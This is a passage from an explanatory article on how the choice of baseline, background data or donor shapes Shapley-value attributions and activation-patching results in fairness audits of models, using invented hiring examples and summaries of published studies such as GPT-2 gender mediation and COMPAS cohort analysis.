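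Merrick and Taly conclude that the choice of background should depend on the question. In their example, a loan applicant with a predicted default risk of 0.28 was rejected. When the applicant was compared with all applicants, income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio each had a Shapley value of 0.00. When the applicant was compared only with accepted applicants, the values were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The second comparison comes closer to answering a rejected applicant's question, and it shows three reasons that the first one misses.

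Using accepted applicants as the baseline also changes the mix of identities. Suppose the company in the hiring example interviews everyone who scores above 0.5. Three-quarters of those it accepts are men, and with this baseline the woman's gender gets a Shapley value of −0.075, twice as large as when the baseline is all applicants. Yet a man with her work history would also have scored 0.5 and been rejected. The −0.075 is gender's correct share of the gap between her score and those of the accepted applicants, but it doesn't mean that she was rejected because of her gender.

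An average over many comparisons can also hide opposite effects. In the variant of the hiring example where women with interrupted histories score 0.6, gender gets a credit of −0.05 when such a woman is compared with a man with a full history, and +0.10 when she is compared with a man with an interrupted one. The average over all the men is −0.0125, which looks like no effect. Merrick and Taly found this pattern in a model of hourly bicycle rentals. The hour of the day got an average credit of only 3 rentals out of a prediction of 210, although it had the largest credit of any feature in over 60% of the individual comparisons. They advise looking at the spread of the credits before relying on the mean.

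Small background samples add noise. With 100 background cases, the 95% confidence interval for the hour's credit ran from −36 to 15 rentals, and with the full test set it ran from 0 to 5.1. Drawing more cases reduces this error, but it can't settle whether to use a background of men or of all applicants. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) explains that this is because changing the background dataset changes the distribution that the method approximates.

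### Credit for a feature the model never reads

Even when everyone in a background sample is real, mixing values from different people can create an impossible person. In *Variable importance without impossible data*, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022) give the example of someone who finished high school before being born. A model's output for such a person may mean little, and a dishonest developer can exploit these artificial combinations. Mase and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues showing that a model can treat real people unfairly and still look fair under SHAP, a popular method for computing Shapley values, because of how the model behaves on such combinations.

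Conditional Shapley values avoid unlikely combinations by averaging only over people who match the person on the features that are present:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X has the same values as x for the features in S ]

E is an average over the population, and X is a person drawn from it. If S contains only gender, v(S) is the average output for women, with whatever work histories they have. Sarpong and Commey note that the marginal and conditional versions generally differ unless the features are independent.

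In the hiring example, the average is 0.625 for all applicants, 0.525 for women and 0.5 for people with interrupted histories. Gender's conditional credit for the woman with an interrupted history is therefore

½ (0.525 − 0.625) + ½ (0.5 − 0.5) = −0.05,

compared with −0.0375 in the marginal version.

Now replace the model with one that ignores gender and gives 0.8 to every full history and 0.5 to every interrupted one. The marginal credit for gender is zero. The conditional credit is not, because women have more interrupted histories. All applicants now average 0.65 and women average 0.575, so gender gets

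½ (0.575 − 0.65) + ½ (0.5 − 0.5) = −0.0375.

This happens to equal the marginal figure for the first model. A report that gave −0.0375 for gender without naming the version of Shapley value could therefore describe either a model that lowers women's scores or one that never receives gender as an input.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same thing in a real model. It predicted the progression of diabetes from body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement, and did not use seven other features in the data, including age and sex. Conditional values gave credit to all seven. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that someone checking whether a model obeys a ban on a feature could wrongly conclude that it doesn't.

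Whether this is a fault depends on what the auditor is looking for. The marginal version suits an auditor who needs to know whether a model uses gender directly. But a model can also rely on a stand-in for gender, as the insurer's prices relied on car colour, and Chen and colleagues say conditional values may be desirable for detecting this. Computing both versions helps separate direct use from reliance on a stand-in. If the marginal credit for gender is zero and the conditional credit isn't, the conditional credit must have come through other features.

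Conditional values can also understate a model's direct use of gender. In the removals example, every good lifter is a man. Learning that an applicant lifts well therefore raises the expected score of the men-only model from 0.9 to 1, just as learning that he is a man does. Each feature gets a credit of 0.05, although the model doesn't use lifting ability. Adding more stand-ins for gender to the analysis would shrink gender's credit further.

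### Comparing people with similar people

Conditional averages are hard to estimate because the data may contain few or no exact matches. Chen and colleagues give the example of someone who is 5.879 feet tall, a height that perhaps nobody else in the data shares. If all of a person's values are unique, conditioning on the first feature in any order leaves only that person in the comparison, so that feature gets all the credit. Sundararajan and Najmi show that averaging over all orders then gives every feature an equal share, even if the model uses only one of them.

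Mase and colleagues' method, cohort Shapley, replaces exact matches with similar people. The researcher defines what counts as similar for each feature, such as being in the same age band. v(S) is the average prediction for the cohort that is similar to the person on every feature in S. The calculation starts with everybody in the data and narrows the cohort one feature at a time. A feature gets a lot of credit if narrowing on it changes the cohort's average prediction a lot.

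The method uses only real people's data and the model's predictions for them, so it works even when the model is secret. Mase and colleagues applied it to records of 5,278 Black and White defendants in Florida and their predictions from COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending. Although COMPAS doesn't take race as an input, the method gave race a positive credit in the predicted risk of every Black defendant and a negative credit in that of every White defendant.

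That result alone doesn't show that the predictions were wrong, since reoffending rates in the data also differed by race. Mase and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the prediction errors (actual outcome minus predicted outcome). The average Shapley value for race was −0.036 for Black defendants and +0.054 for White defendants. Black defendants had reoffended less often than predicted and White defendants more often, and both effects were statistically significant.

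These credits are conditional, so they don't show how race and the predictions came to be connected. Mase and colleagues cite another analysis that found no evidence that COMPAS scores depend on race except through age and criminal history. They also acknowledge that the dataset is controversial and probably inadequate for judging COMPAS itself.

Cohorts make the comparison easier to inspect, because the researcher can list the people in each one, but they still need a baseline. The starting cohort is the whole dataset, so the credits explain a difference from the dataset's average. The researcher must also define similarity, and choices such as how to group race or age can change the results.

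### What the uniqueness theorem leaves open

People often defend Shapley values by citing a theorem that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. It shows that only one way of dividing the payoff of a game has all of these properties:

- The shares add up to the total.
- A player who never changes the payoff gets nothing.
- Two players who always contribute equally get equal shares.
- If two games are added together, each player's shares add together too.

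Sundararajan and Najmi explain why gender can have more than one fair credit even though each game has only one fair division. The theorem applies to v, the payoff for each set of players, but a model supplies only f. Turning f into v requires a rule for filling in missing features, and each rule gives a different game with its own unique division. The credits of −0.10, −0.0375 and −0.05 for the same woman therefore all have the four properties.

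The properties also guarantee less than they seem to. In the conditional version, a feature that the model ignores can still change v, so it can get credit despite the second property. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore looked for a division whose properties hold for the model itself. They prove that single-baseline Shapley values are the only method that satisfies their list of properties, which includes giving no credit to unused features and giving the same answer when a feature's units or zero point change.

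The last requirement would rule out getting both 0 and −10 for the same man, provided that the analyst recodes the baseline along with the data. An all-zeros baseline fails this condition because it stays at 0 when the meaning of 0 changes. But the new theorem takes x′ as given, just as the old one took v as given. It determines how to divide f(x) − f(x′), but not which x′ to use.

Shapley's averaging might still settle the older dispute over the 0.20 gap between men and women in the hiring example, where the direct effect of gender is 0.15 or 0.05 depending on the reference group. Treating the scoring and the histories as two players gives each of them

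½ × 0.15 + ½ × 0.05 = 0.10.

With this method, the parts add up exactly to the gap, and they stay the same if men and women trade places as the reference group. A researcher also can't choose the order that gives the more convenient answer.

The company may want to know what women would gain from being scored as men or what men would lose from being scored as women, and the average of 0.10 still matches neither. It is a reasonable summary only for someone who cares about an equal mixture of men's and women's CVs. In the variant where the direct effect is 0.125 in favour of men by one calculation and 0.025 in favour of women by the other, averaging gives 0.05 in favour of men and hides the disagreement about who benefits.

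Giving both orders equal weight is also an assumption. Gender can affect someone's work history, but not the reverse, so one could argue for always changing gender first. Some versions of Shapley values use such causal knowledge. Chen and colleagues object that these versions need a diagram of which features cause which, and that this diagram is unknown in the vast majority of applications.

### Baselines with a neutral output

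Another approach defines neutrality by the model's output rather than by the person. In *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) start from the score at which a decision changes, such as 0.5 for a bank that rejects anyone with a higher predicted risk. They use an input with exactly this score as the baseline, so the Shapley values explain what moved a person to one side of the threshold.

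This gives f(x′) a clear meaning, but many different inputs can have the same score. In the hiring example, a man and a woman with interrupted histories both score 0.5, so both are neutral by this definition if 0.5 is the threshold. A woman with a full history scores 0.6. If the man is the baseline, her gender gets −0.10 and her history +0.20. If the baseline is the woman with an interrupted history, gender gets 0 and history +0.10. The total is 0.10 both times, and we can't tell from the neutral output whether gender counted against her.

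Izzo and colleagues narrow the choice of baseline by setting every feature to the same percentile of its own distribution, with the scale reversed for features that lower the score. They then adjust the percentile until the output reaches the threshold. Their proof that such a baseline exists assumes that every feature varies continuously, which is not true of gender coded as 0 or 1. As the percentile rises, the baseline switches from one gender to the other, and the output may go from below the threshold to above it without ever equaling it.

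Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, propose learning the baseline from the model. They break its output into patterns, which are combinations of features that together add to or subtract from the output. A truly absent feature should trigger no patterns, so they look for the baseline that leaves the fewest. For example, take the function

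f = (p − 2)(q − 3)

at p = 3 and q = 4, where its value is 1. With a baseline of p = 2 and q = 3, there is a single pattern and each feature gets 0.5. With a baseline of 1 for both, the function breaks into extra patterns, and p gets −1 while q gets 0.

That is a good argument when the function has an obvious "off" position, but gender has none. If the baseline in the hiring example must be one of the four kinds of applicant, the fewest-patterns rule picks a man with an interrupted history. Explaining all the applicants then takes an average of 0.625 patterns each, leaving out the baseline score, compared with 0.875 if the baseline is a woman with an interrupted history. The rule picks the man only because most of the applicants with full histories are men, and it would pick the woman if most of them were women. It finds the shortest description of the model and its applicants, which is no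 reason to treat either gender as the absence of gender.

Integrated gradients, the method that often uses a black image as its baseline, needs the same choice. Its formula is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

Here α runs along a straight line from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and the fraction is the rate at which the output changes with feature i. Shapley values switch each feature from its baseline value to its input value in a single step, so the two methods can disagree even with the same baseline. For the cube of p + q, with p = 5, q = 1 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives p 180 and q 36, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46. Sundararajan and Najmi show that each method is the only one to satisfy its own list of properties. For gender, the straight line passes through applicants who are 10% or 50% female, so the problem of the half-male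 person recurs all along the path. Averaging over baselines from the training data is possible here too, but *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* observes that one must then choose a distribution instead of a baseline, and it does not name a best option.

Tests with users haven't shown which version is best either. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions, including zero and mean baselines, background samples and conditional values. It used the same computational method for all eight, so that differences in the results would come from the definitions. No version did best on every technical measure. In the same study, 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases with and without the explanations, for a total of 3,735 reviews. None of the versions made the reviewers' decisions more accurate, but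 the explanations consistently made the reviewers more confident. An auditor therefore can't treat users' confidence in an explanation as evidence that its baseline is good.

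## Choosing what to patch in when locating identity inside a model

An identity swap can show that a model treats two groups differently, but not which parts of the model are responsible. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, looked for those parts in GPT-2, an early family of language models from OpenAI. One of their prompts was "The nurse said that". The model gave "he" a 3.1% chance of being the next word and "she" a 22.4% chance, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the chances were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They measured the effect of changing "nurse" to "man" as the proportional change in this ratio:

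13.1 / 0.14 − 1 = 92.6.

The baseline here is the nurse, whose gender isn't in the prompt. With the man as the baseline, the same difference would be 0.14 / 13.1 − 1 = −0.99.

The 92.6 reflects both stereotyping and the preference for "he" that even an unbiased model should have after "The man said that". A model with no stereotype about nurses would give "he" and "she" equal chances after "The nurse said that", a ratio of 1. If its ratio after "The man said that" stayed at 13.1, the effect would still be 12.1 rather than zero.

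To find the components that carry the effect, Vig and colleagues used activation patching:

1. Run the model on "The man said that" and save its activations. This run is the donor.
2. Run the model on "The nurse said that", but overwrite one activation at the word "nurse" with the saved one from the word "man". This run is the recipient.
3. Compare the ratio of "he" to "she" with the ratio in an ordinary run on the nurse prompt.
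4. Repeat with other activations.

If a patch moves the ratio from 0.14 towards 13.1, the patched component carries information that distinguishes "man" from "nurse". Vig and colleagues ran this test on 2,873 prompts built from 169 professions. For professions that people associate with men, such as doctor, the donor was "woman". In GPT-2 Small, patching 4% of the neurons (the individual numbers in an activation) had as much effect as patching all of them, and over half of that 4% were in the word embeddings or the first layer after them.

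They also tried a gender-neutral reference, with "person" as the donor and "they" as the measured pronoun. In four versions of GPT-2, the average effect was between 7.5 and 12.5, compared with between 97 and 131 when the donors were "man" and "woman". They mapped the neutral effect in GPT-2 Medium and found that it was spread fairly evenly over the layers. They concluded that GPT-2 hadn't learned a distinct representation of gender-neutral references.

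The donor and the pronoun changed together, so the smaller effect doesn't show that "person" is a more neutral donor than "man". Vig and colleagues warn that singular "they" was rare in GPT-2's training data. The researchers also couldn't separate it from the plural. In "The accountant said that they need to pay taxes", for example, "they" may refer to other people. Patching from "person" while still comparing "he" with "she" would have isolated the effect of the donor. Even then, "person" would be neutral only if the model didn't treat it as male by default.

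### What each donor can find

The choice of donor determines which components a patch can detect. Suppose, to extend the invented hiring example, that three components affect the CV's score:

- The any-gender component switches on when the prompt states a gender, and lowers the score by 0.03.
- The "woman" component switches on when that gender is "woman", and lowers the score by 0.04.
- The nonsense component switches on when the prompt contains something like "abc", and lowers the score by 0.10.

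Starting from 0.65, these give the earlier scores of 0.62 for the man, 0.58 for the woman and 0.55 for "abc". The table shows how the woman's score changes when a researcher overwrites one component at a time.

| Donor | Any-gender component | "Woman" component | Nonsense component |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man's run | 0 | +0.04 | 0 |
| The mean of the man's and woman's runs | 0 | +0.02 | 0 |
| A run with no gender stated | +0.03 | +0.04 | 0 |
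| A run with "abc" | +0.03 | +0.04 | −0.10 |
| Zeros | +0.03 | +0.04 | 0 |

When the man's run is the donor, the any-gender component has the same activation in both runs, so overwriting it changes nothing. A researcher who only swapped "woman" for "man" would conclude that this component has no role in handling gender, although it lowers the model's output by 0.03 for every applicant who states a gender.

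The placeholder "abc" does reveal the any-gender component, but it also reveals one unrelated to gender.

Zeros match the no-gender run in this table only because the three components happen to be at zero when they are off, and in a real model they may not be. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) repeats an earlier objection that the zero point of an activation is arbitrary. If the "woman" component held +1 for a woman and −1 for a man, zero would be halfway between them, and patching in a zero would raise the woman's score by 0.02 instead of 0.04. The meaning of a zero activation depends on how the model codes gender, just as the meaning of an all-zeros baseline for Shapley values depends on how a programmer coded it. Zeros can also put a model into a state it never reaches in normal use, so the output may change just because the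 patch has disrupted the model.

Patching in a mean over a dataset keeps the model closer to its normal range. As Miller and colleagues point out, it deletes only information that varies across the dataset. If every CV in the dataset states a gender, the any-gender component always equals its mean, so patching in the mean can't reveal that component's effect. If half the CVs state no gender, patching in the mean raises the woman's score by 0.015. The result depends on the mix of texts in the dataset, just as a Shapley value depends on the background sample.

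The run with no gender stated does best in the table, but it is the hardest donor to use. Patching normally copies an activation from one position in a prompt to the matching position in another. A prompt without the word "woman" has no position to match it, and every later word moves one position earlier. Researchers can avoid this problem by replacing the word with one that splits into the same number of tokens. The replacement has to be another identity, a placeholder or a placebo attribute, such as "tall".

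### Patching in both directions

For each pair of runs, a researcher can copy the man's activations into the woman's run or the woman's into the man's. In the hiring example, the two patches have equal and opposite effects because the components act independently. When components interact, the effects may not be equal and opposite.

Suppose that a CV contains both the label "woman" and a woman's first name. One component responds to the label and another to the name. The results of patching a single component depend on how the model combines the two:

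| When the model lowers the score by 0.04 | Man's activation into the woman's run | Woman's activation into the man's run |
|---|---|---|
| If either component is on | 0 | −0.04 |
| Only if both components are on | +0.04 | 0 |

In the first row, replacing the label component in the woman's run does nothing, because the name component is still on. A researcher who tested each component in turn, but only in that direction, would miss both. In the second row, a researcher who worked only in the other direction would miss both. Heimersheim and Nanda describe both cases in general terms and note that some real models have backup components that take over when researchers disable the main one.

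In activation patching, the "clean" run is the one that shows the behaviour under study, and the other run is "corrupted". Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the behaviour depends on the component. These labels suit a prompt with a right answer, such as the location of the Colosseum, but they are a poor fit for identity, because calling the man's run clean and the woman's run corrupted makes men the reference group.

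The two directions sometimes give similar results. Vig and colleagues also studied sentences about two people, swapping "she" for "he" and patching attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. They measured an indirect effect by changing only the head, and a direct effect by changing the pronoun while holding the head at its original value. These are Pearl's two effects, with the head in the role that work history plays in hiring. For the most influential heads in GPT-2 Small, the two added up to roughly the total effect, which can happen only if patching has about the same effect in both directions.

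### Patching an identity into a neutral text

Another option is to make the recipient neutral instead of the donor. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 hospital notes about women with anxiety and replaced words such as "she" and "Mrs." with "patient". They then asked the open-weight model OLMo-7B-Instruct whether each patient was at risk of depression. They ran the notes once with an activation patched in from the last word of "The patient is Male" and once with one from "The patient is Female". Averaged over four wordings of the question, the model judged 3.5 percentage points more patients to be at risk with the female patch than with the male one. Stating the gender in the prompt gave almost the same difference, 3.6 points.

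This design could help separate a penalty from a premium, because the unpatched note provides an anonymous result. But Ahsan and colleagues report the difference between the two patched versions, which doesn't show whether "female" raises the model's estimate of the risk or "male" lowers it. The unpatched notes also may not be neutral, because they all describe women and the model may infer this from other clues.

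The researchers also doubled the size of the donor activations, because an earlier experiment had shown that normal-sized ones could fail. In that experiment, the model made 94% of the patients women when asked to describe a typical patient with multiple sclerosis. Copying in the activation for "Male" at its normal size didn't change the patients' gender, but doubling it made every patient a man. This shows that researchers can steer the model's choice of gender. It is weaker evidence that the model normally uses this activation to make the choice, since the sentence "The patient is Male" never produced an activation that large.

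Patching towards "female" worked without enlarging the activation. The model originally described 8% of patients with colon cancer as women. Patching in an activation from a prompt about preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, raised this to 96%. The two donor activations came from different kinds of prompt, so this isn't a clean comparison of directions, but it shows why a researcher shouldn't assume that a patch that works in one direction will work in the other.

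Race was harder to change than gender. Patching a single layer had a smaller effect even after scaling, and patching several neighbouring layers at once worked better. If a patch to one layer does nothing, the model may still be using the identity, because other layers may carry the same information.

### A "neutral" persona that improves the answers

*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* draws a stronger conclusion from a baseline it treats as neutral. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Before each question, they told the model that it was, for example, "an Asian student" or "a White student". The base persona was "a helpful assistant".

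They then patched activations from the base persona's run into the runs of the Asian and White students. This shifted the model toward the correct answers more than patching from a persona similar to the recipient did. The researchers reasoned that, because the base persona is neutral, the improvement suggests that the overwritten components had been introducing bias.

Their choice of questions makes an improvement likely whatever the donor is. For each pair of personas, they kept only the questions that the donor persona got right and the recipient got wrong. The recipient therefore started with no correct answers, and every donor activation came from a run that had ended in the correct answer. These are the numbers of questions for five of the ten pairs:

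| Donor | Recipient | Only the donor was right (kept) | Only the recipient was right (dropped) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | Asian student | 262 | 227 |
| Helpful assistant | White student | 300 | 246 |
| Good student | Bad student | 272 | 245 |
| Dumb student | Bad student | 237 | 255 |
| Asian student | Yellow student | 185 | 198 |

In the last two rows, the dumb student answered fewer questions correctly than the bad student, and the Asian student fewer than the "Yellow" student. Yet patching the most influential layers helped the correct answer in all ten pairs, including these two. This is a problem for the researchers' reasoning, which would imply that the bad student's components introduce a bias that the dumb student's activations remove.

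The researchers patched in only one direction. They could also have taken the 227 questions that only the Asian student got right and patched from the Asian student into the helpful assistant. The answers would probably have improved again, and by the same argument the "neutral" persona would seem to be introducing the bias.

The full counts are a fairer test of whether naming a race hurts the model's answers. They imply that the helpful assistant got 7,108 questions right, the Asian student 7,073 and the White student 7,054. The Asian student scored a quarter of a percentage point below the assistant, which could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.1). The White student scored 0.4 points below it (p is about 0.02), but this is only one of many possible comparisons among 17 personas. The dumb student got 7,061 right, more than the White student, so differences of this size don't seem to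 mean much.

Even a reliable difference wouldn't isolate the effect of race. Changing "an Asian student" to "a helpful assistant" removes the race, but also adds a favourable adjective and changes the role. The word "student" is probably not the main cause of the difference, because the good student got 7,106 questions right, almost the same number as the helpful assistant. But the difference could still arise either because "Asian" lowers the score or because "helpful" and "good" raise it. Placebo attributes, as in "a tall student" or "a left-handed student", would make better donors, and a fair test would use all the questions.

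The same experiments give better evidence about where the model handles personas, because finding those locations doesn't require a neutral donor. For every pair, patching had its largest effects in the first three MLP layers, which process each token separately, and in attention layers 9 to 11. In the first MLP layer, patching only the identity word worked nearly as well as patching every word. The researchers infer that the early layers build a representation of the persona, which the attention layers then use.

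They also identified several attention heads that attend more to race words than to other personas. They measured each head's attention to an identity as the difference from a baseline, which was the head's average over all the identities, including "good" and "dumb". If all the personas had been racial, a head that attends equally to every race would have shown no difference from this baseline.

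### Whether a closer fit means a more neutral baseline

Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, compared two kinds of donor in four models. They wrote 660 prompts about 165 groups, such as "Consider yourself liberals. We are so", for the models to continue. One donor replaced the group with "abc". The other kept the group but replaced "we" with "they".

They scored a prompt by adding up the probabilities of positive next words and subtracting those of negative ones. Then they estimated how much the score would change if they patched each connection between two components, and ranked the connections by this estimate. The highest-ranked connections form a circuit, meaning a small part of the model that is supposed to produce the behaviour. To test a circuit, they disabled everything except the top 30 connections and measured the faithfulness gap:

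gap = |score of the full model − score of the circuit|

A gap of zero would mean that the circuit reproduces the full model's score exactly. These are the results for the "we" prompts:

| Model | Full model's score | Gap, "abc" donor | Gap, "they" donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.277 | 0.168 | 0.181 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.250 | 0.214 | 0.219 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.175 | 0.142 | 0.155 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.233 | 0.150 | 0.185 |

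The "abc" donor gave the smaller gap in all four models, and in 14 of the 16 comparisons that Prama and colleagues made, which included "they" prompts and a second way of scoring. They therefore suggest that removing the identity is a cleaner comparison than changing the pronoun, and used "abc" in their later experiments.

The advantage is small, between 0.005 and 0.035 in the table, and neither donor led to a circuit that fits well. For GPT-2 Small, a gap of 0.168 means that the 30 connections alone scored either 0.109 or 0.445, compared with 0.277 for the full model. With the "abc" donor, the gap is between 61% and 86% of the full model's score. Llama-2 has the smallest gap but also the smallest full score, and its gap is a larger share of that score than GPT-2 Small's. Thirty connections are very few, though, since even GPT-2 Small has 32,491.

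Even a perfect fit wouldn't show that a baseline is neutral. In the hiring example, take a circuit that consists of only the "woman" component. Keep that component as it is in the woman's run and overwrite everything else with activations from the donor:

| Donor for everything outside the circuit | Score of the circuit | Gap from the woman's 0.58 |
|---|---|---|
| The man's run | 0.58 | 0 |
| A run with no gender stated | 0.61 | 0.03 |
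| A run with "abc" | 0.51 | 0.07 |

The man's run gives a perfect fit because the any-gender component is on for him too, so patching in his run supplies that component's effect even though the circuit leaves it out. The man's CV is more like the woman's than a CV with no gender is, but that doesn't make it a more neutral baseline. If a researcher used the woman's own run as the donor, even a circuit with no components would fit perfectly.

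Miller and colleagues found this sensitivity in well-known circuits in real models. They tested published circuits with different kinds of ablation, which disables parts of a model by overwriting them. Seemingly minor changes in the method often led to very different faithfulness scores. They conclude that these scores reflect the researcher's choices as well as the circuit, because the choice of ablation helps define the task the circuit has to perform.

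A circuit can also matter to a behaviour without being specific to it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five models. When they found the circuits with a refined version of the method that Prama and colleagues used, disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. These circuits consisted of whole attention heads and MLP blocks. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific, but the neurons varied greatly from one example to the next.

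Comparing the connections themselves would show more directly how much the donor matters. Prama and colleagues measured the overlap between the top 300 connections for "we" prompts and those for "they" prompts. It ranged from 76% in GPT-2 Small to 33% in Llama-3, compared with less than 1% for random sets of connections. They also measured overlap before and after further training. They describe the circuits as unstable between patching in "abc" and changing the pronoun, but they don't report the overlap between the connections found with each method. The small differences in the faithfulness gap can't establish this instability, because two circuits can fit equally well and have no connections in common.

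The two donors could both be valid even if their circuits overlap little, because they test different things. The "abc" donor changes the group and keeps "we", so patching it in identifies connections that respond to which group the prompt names. Connections that respond to whether the speaker belongs to that group are identified with the other donor, which keeps the group and changes "we". A researcher studying favouritism towards one's own group needs the second comparison, even if its circuit fits slightly less well.

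### Testing the donor

A patch can change a model's output because it carries an identity or because it damages the computation. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, tested which was happening in Mistral-7B when the model predicted how groups such as Asian Hindus or White Mormons would answer Pew Research Center survey questions. Robbani replaced one attention head's activation with its activation from another group's run. If the head carried the group's identity, the prediction should have moved towards the other group's real answers, but for groups defined by race and religion it moved away from those answers.

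Robbani then repeated the patch with different donors, using 12 pairs of groups and 20 questions for each pair:

| Donor | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|
| The other group in the pair | Moved away from that group's real answers (t = −2.4, p = 0.005) |
| The same activation with its 128 numbers shuffled | Moved about twice as far, but in no consistent direction (t = −0.1) |
| Two other groups, chosen at random | Tended to move the same way as with the real donor, but not significantly |

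Here t is the average movement towards the group's real answers, divided by its standard error. The shuffled donor contains the same numbers as the real one, so it has the same size and average, but the numbers are in a meaningless order. Measuring only how far the predictions moved would have made the shuffled donor seem twice as important as the real one. House numbers and star signs caused the same problem in tests of prompts.

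The shuffled donor shows that the consistent movement needs a coherent activation and isn't just a result of disruption. Only the donors from the other groups test whether the movement depends on the particular group. The difference between them and the real donor had a p-value of 0.073, so it's unclear whether the head responds to this particular group or to a change of identity in general.

Robbani averaged the 20 questions for each pair before calculating these p-values, because answers about the same two groups aren't independent. Treating them as independent can change the conclusion. In another experiment, Robbani patched each of the model's 32 layers in turn and looked for the one with the most reliable effect. For race and religion, the best layer had a p-value of 0.0005 when all 240 results counted as independent, but 0.12 when each of the 12 pairs counted as one result. Both p-values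 account for picking the best of 32 layers.

A patch's effect should also be compared with the effect of replacing the whole identity in the prompt. That full swap moved Mistral's predictions by less than 2% of their average error, so a patch that copies in part of the identity should have only a small effect. In the clearest result, for groups defined by race and political ideology, patching all 32 heads in one layer achieved 42% of the full swap's effect. When Robbani made the patch's change five times as large, the predictions moved away from the target group's real answers for all three kinds of group tested, so enlarging the patch doesn't solve the problem of small effects.

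Several checks are worth running before attributing the effect of a patch to an identity:

| Check | Result to expect if the patch carries the identity |
|---|---|
| Self-patch: copy a run's activation back into the same run | No change at all |
| Shuffled donor | No movement in a consistent direction |
| Other identities as donors | Movement towards those identities, not the original one |
| Placebo attribute as donor | Less movement, or movement in a different direction |
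| Same donor, random component | A smaller effect |
| Opposite direction | The reverse effect, unless components interact |

The self-patch catches programming errors, such as copying an activation to the wrong word. Robbani ran it on three pairs for each kind of group. The placebo attribute is the only donor in the table that can show whether the model is reacting specifically to a stated identity or to any personal detail. Robbani used only identities as donors, so those results can't distinguish between the two.

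Prama and colleagues ran the check with random components. In Llama-3, patching the top 1% of connections lowered the bias score by 35.6%, while patching the same number of random connections lowered it by 9.9%, so the chosen connections matter more to the score. But both patches cut the model's performance on a common-sense test by about half, so part of the 35.6% may come from general damage rather than removing a bias.

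Patching in both directions would also have exposed the problem with the helpful assistant, as long as the researchers used the same rule for choosing questions in both. If patching from the assistant into the Asian student improves the answers, and so does patching from the Asian student into the assistant, the improvement comes from the choice of questions. When all the questions are included, a patch can make right answers wrong as well as correct wrong ones, so subtracting the number of new errors from the number of corrections shows whether the donor helps.

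## Choosing where to set an identity direction when removing it

To remove only gender, a researcher can edit the activation along an identity direction instead of patching in a whole activation. An identity direction is a direction in activation space that separates inputs signalling different groups. This edit needs no donor, but it does need a baseline, which is the value that replaces the one removed.

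To find an identity direction, researchers usually run the model on many inputs from each of two groups, A and B, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. Dividing the result by its length gives a vector v of length 1. For any activation h, the dot product h·v measures how far h lies along v.

Zeroing removes everything that lies along the direction:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

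Shifting does the same and then adds a chosen amount c:

h′ = h − (h·v)v + cv

After shifting, every input has the value c on the direction. Zeroing is the special case where c is 0.

In an invented example, group A averages 6 on the direction and group B averages 2. To connect this with the hiring example, let A be men and B be women, and suppose the score rises by 0.01 for each unit along the direction. The average man then scores 0.62 and the average woman 0.58, as before. After the edit, both get the same score, which depends on c:

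| Value of c | Where it comes from | What it assumes | Score for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The origin | Zero means "no gender" | 0.56 |
| 2 | Women's average | Women are the reference group | 0.58 |
| 4 | The midpoint | Neutral is equally far from both groups | 0.60 |
| 5 | The average if 75% of inputs are men | The mix in the data is the right one | 0.61 |
| 6 | Men's average | Men are the reference group | 0.62 |

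Zero lies beyond the women's average, on the side away from the men. Setting the direction to zero therefore makes every applicant look "more female" than the average woman, and both scores drop below what women got originally. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, object that zeroing treats the origin as a meaningful default without justification. They instead set the direction to its average over inputs where the behaviour they study is absent. Gender has no such inputs, except perhaps prompts that don't state one.

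The population average has a mathematical argument in its favour, which is that it changes the activations least. The average squared distance that the groups' averages move is

0.75 × (6 − c)² + 0.25 × (2 − c)².

The mean squared change is smallest at c = 5, the overall average, where it equals 3, compared with 4 at the midpoint and 28 at zero. *LEACE* (2023), a method for erasing a concept from activations, follows the same principle and leaves the overall average unchanged. But the smallest change isn't necessarily neutral. Activations for women move three units and those for men only one, because the data contain more men.

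### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks used shifting in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave models 111 real IT résumés, varied the names and pronouns to signal that the applicant was a Black or White man or woman, and asked whether to interview the applicant. Each prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. In simple prompts, these instructions kept the average race gaps in four open-weight models to 2 percentage points or less.

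Adding realistic details, such as a description of Meta's culture from its careers pages, brought back gaps of up to 12 points. The gaps favoured Black applicants and women, as in the 29-model hiring audit. In three commercial models, the gaps persisted even after Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages about diversity.

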